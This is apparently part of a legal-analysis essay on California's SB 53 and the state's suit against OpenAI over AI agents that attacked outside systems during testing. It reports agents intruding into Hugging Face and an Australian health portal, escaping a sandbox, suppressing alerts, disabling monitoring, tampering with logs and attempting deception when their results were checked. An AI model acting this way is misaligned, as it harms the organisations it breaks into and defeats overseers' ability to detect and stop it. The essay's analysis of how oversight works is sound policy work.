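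OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53. Its proposal would require monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That duty would have covered the Hugging Face tests without anyone having to measure the harm or decide whether oversight was meaningful.

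The incident already affects the forward-looking duties, because OpenAI can no longer call an unsupervised attack during testing unforeseeable. Other developers would also have trouble making that claim, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems.

### An intrusion discovered later

California's complaint describes another intrusion a month earlier, in June, when an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The portal was apparently for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public data, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta's office lists government databases with health information among the attacks that OpenAI and others identified only after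 the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. News reports of the suit don't give the date when the portal access was discovered, but if OpenAI learned of it in August, about two months had passed.

A review in August, however thorough, could help to show what the agent had done in June, but it could not make that conduct supervised. The two-month gap suggests that nobody was watching the agent, though somebody may have seen its activity and failed to recognize an intrusion.

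Regardless of how sensitive the data was, the delay also meant that OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July without knowing that its agents could get into other organizations' systems. Had it discovered the access in June, it might have kept the tests switched off.

### Control before, during and after

Control before an act has the advantage that nobody needs to react quickly. A person can decide what an agent may reach, which tools it gets and whether to run it at all. But she can plan only for what she foresees, and the agents escaped through flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The decision to resume testing on 7 July probably influenced events more than any other human decision that month. The people who made it knew that agents had just taken over an internal service. They could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not consider or approve anything like it.

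Live monitoring can catch what nobody foresaw. It depends on an alert, a person who understands it and a way to stop the agent. Each takes time, and a single action can be enough to delete a database. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Spread evenly over five days, that is about 147 an hour, so a two-hour delay at that pace would have allowed nearly 300 more, some of them harmless.

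The September reviewers were delayed but intervened while the run was still going, so a court should have little trouble calling their intervention meaningful with respect to whatever the agent would have done next. It is harder to say that they oversaw the contact with the chatbot, which was over by then.

A developer can reasonably argue that review after the fact counts as oversight, as it does in auditing. Nobody can watch thousands of agents in real time. A careful review also reveals causes that a person watching a screen would miss, and it can change how the developer trains and confines its next model.

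But auditors influence people partly because people expect to be caught. An AI agent may not be deterred in the same way, and the agents in the ExploitGym tests responded to a check on their results with attempted deception. The developer's argument would also let a company take any incident out of the definition by investigating it well. OpenAI's August report came from a long human review of the July attack. If that review counted as oversight of the attack, the duty to report would disappear just as the company learned what had happened.

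The objection loses its force if a review can still influence later events. OpenAI's review on 5 July came after the takeover of its internal service but before the intrusion into Hugging Face. It could have been the most important act of supervision that summer if the company had kept the tests off until it understood the message board.

Some acts can also be undone. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and the bank holds each payment for 24 hours. A bookkeeper who checks the list every evening and cancels the wrong payments is supervising the agent, even though she sees each payment only after the agent orders it. If she checked once a month, she would find most wrong payments too late to cancel them. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not undo the exposure of its private code to OpenAI's agents. Restoring a hospital's records from a backup would reverse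 the deletion, but not the harm to patients turned away in the meantime.

A court could therefore ask what the reviewer could still change when she looked. Under that test, a company that stopped an attack halfway through in response to an alert would get credit, but only for the half it prevented.

### A power to intervene that nobody used

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at what the agents were doing and advised that the test could continue. On 11 July, OpenAI had the same power to stop the test, but nobody considered using it. The agents carried on both times, but the human involvement was very different.

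The staff made a judgment in June that looks poor in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But a supervisor who examines a situation and decides not to intervene is still supervising, just as a driving instructor is when she lets a pupil take a corner without braking for them. A rule that counted only interventions would also encourage people to interrupt agents needlessly so that their employer could show a court evidence of oversight.

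No one made such a judgment about Hugging Face in July. If the ability to stop a model were enough by itself, almost every model on a developer's own computers would be under human oversight, because someone can always cut the power. Copyright law distinguishes being able to supervise from actually supervising. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the federal appeals court for California held that a music-sharing service that had the right and ability to police its users could be liable for failing to do so fully.

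An engineer who relies on alarms is a harder case. A nurse at a hospital's monitoring station can go an hour without looking at a particular patient and still be supervising them, if an alarm will alert her when their heart rhythm changes. The same could be true of an engineer on call for 1,000 agents. But if one patient's alarm is disconnected, nobody is monitoring that patient, even if the nurse thinks she is. OpenAI's alarms worked for some of its internal systems but did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

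### Who has to prove it, and with what

In a suit over an unreported attack, California's Evidence Code would require the state to prove that meaningful oversight was absent. The code puts the burden of proof on the party whose claim depends on a fact, and in civil cases that party must usually show that the fact is more likely true than not. It is hard to prove that something didn't happen, especially if the only witnesses and logs are the defendant's.

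Several legal rules can make this easier. If a business regularly records a type of event, California courts may accept a missing record as evidence that the event did not occur. So if OpenAI's systems log every alert that staff open, and the log for 11 to 13 July has no entry about outside networks, the state can use the missing entry as evidence that staff opened no such alert. The Evidence Code also lets a court distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. In *Wolf v. Superior Court* (2003), a contract dispute over royalties from the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, the California Court of Appeal said that the burden of proof can shift to a defendant who alone controls the necessary financial records. A state could ask a court to apply the same reasoning to monitoring records, though a judge might hesitate to extend it from a contract dispute to a penalty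 case.

The most useful records would show when each alert came in, who opened it, what information that person saw, what she decided and when the agents stopped. For 27 June, they would show whether the staff knew that agents had taken over a service or thought they were looking at harmless scanning. For 20 September, they would show what happened during the two hours between detection and intervention. If reviewers spent that time working out how to stop the run safely, they were supervising it, but if the alert sat unread, supervision began only when someone opened it.

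The agents' own logs are less reliable because some agents tried to tamper with them. According to the Associated Press, the complaint also says OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A log that shows no alerts could therefore mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that an agent suppressed them. Companies would have better evidence if they kept these records on systems that the agents being tested can't reach.

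The state must first get the records. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to Myrow. Forkast reports that they warned in their letter that OpenAI could face sanctions if it did not. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, quoted by Myrow, thinks pretrial disclosure in the California case could produce "a fuller accounting" of events. An early settlement would prevent that.

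### When a description of monitoring misleads

The same records can be used to check what a developer has told the public. SB 53 covers a claim about monitoring if it concerns how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Bonta attributes to OpenAI an assurance of "constant oversight", which could mean that software always monitors the tests or that people do, though most readers would probably think of people. If internal logs showed that software had been running but that nobody received alerts about outside networks, the assurance would be true of the software but would mislead readers who took it to mean people.

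The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect a company that honestly misjudged how well its monitoring worked. The company would find it harder to rely on the exemption once its staff had investigated alerts that contradicted its claim. OpenAI could therefore use the 27 June record to show that people were supervising that day's activity, but the record could also count against the company if it kept saying that its agents could not escape their test environment.

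In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A promise of "human oversight" in a framework would invite the same dispute over wording.

A company that advertised detection "within minutes" would have been telling the truth about the run of 20 September, but a customer would probably assume that the company could also stop an agent within minutes. The company would do better to say what its software watches, who receives the alerts at night and how long it usually takes to halt a run. In its current suit, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, a small fraction of SB 53's maximum penalty for a misleading statement.
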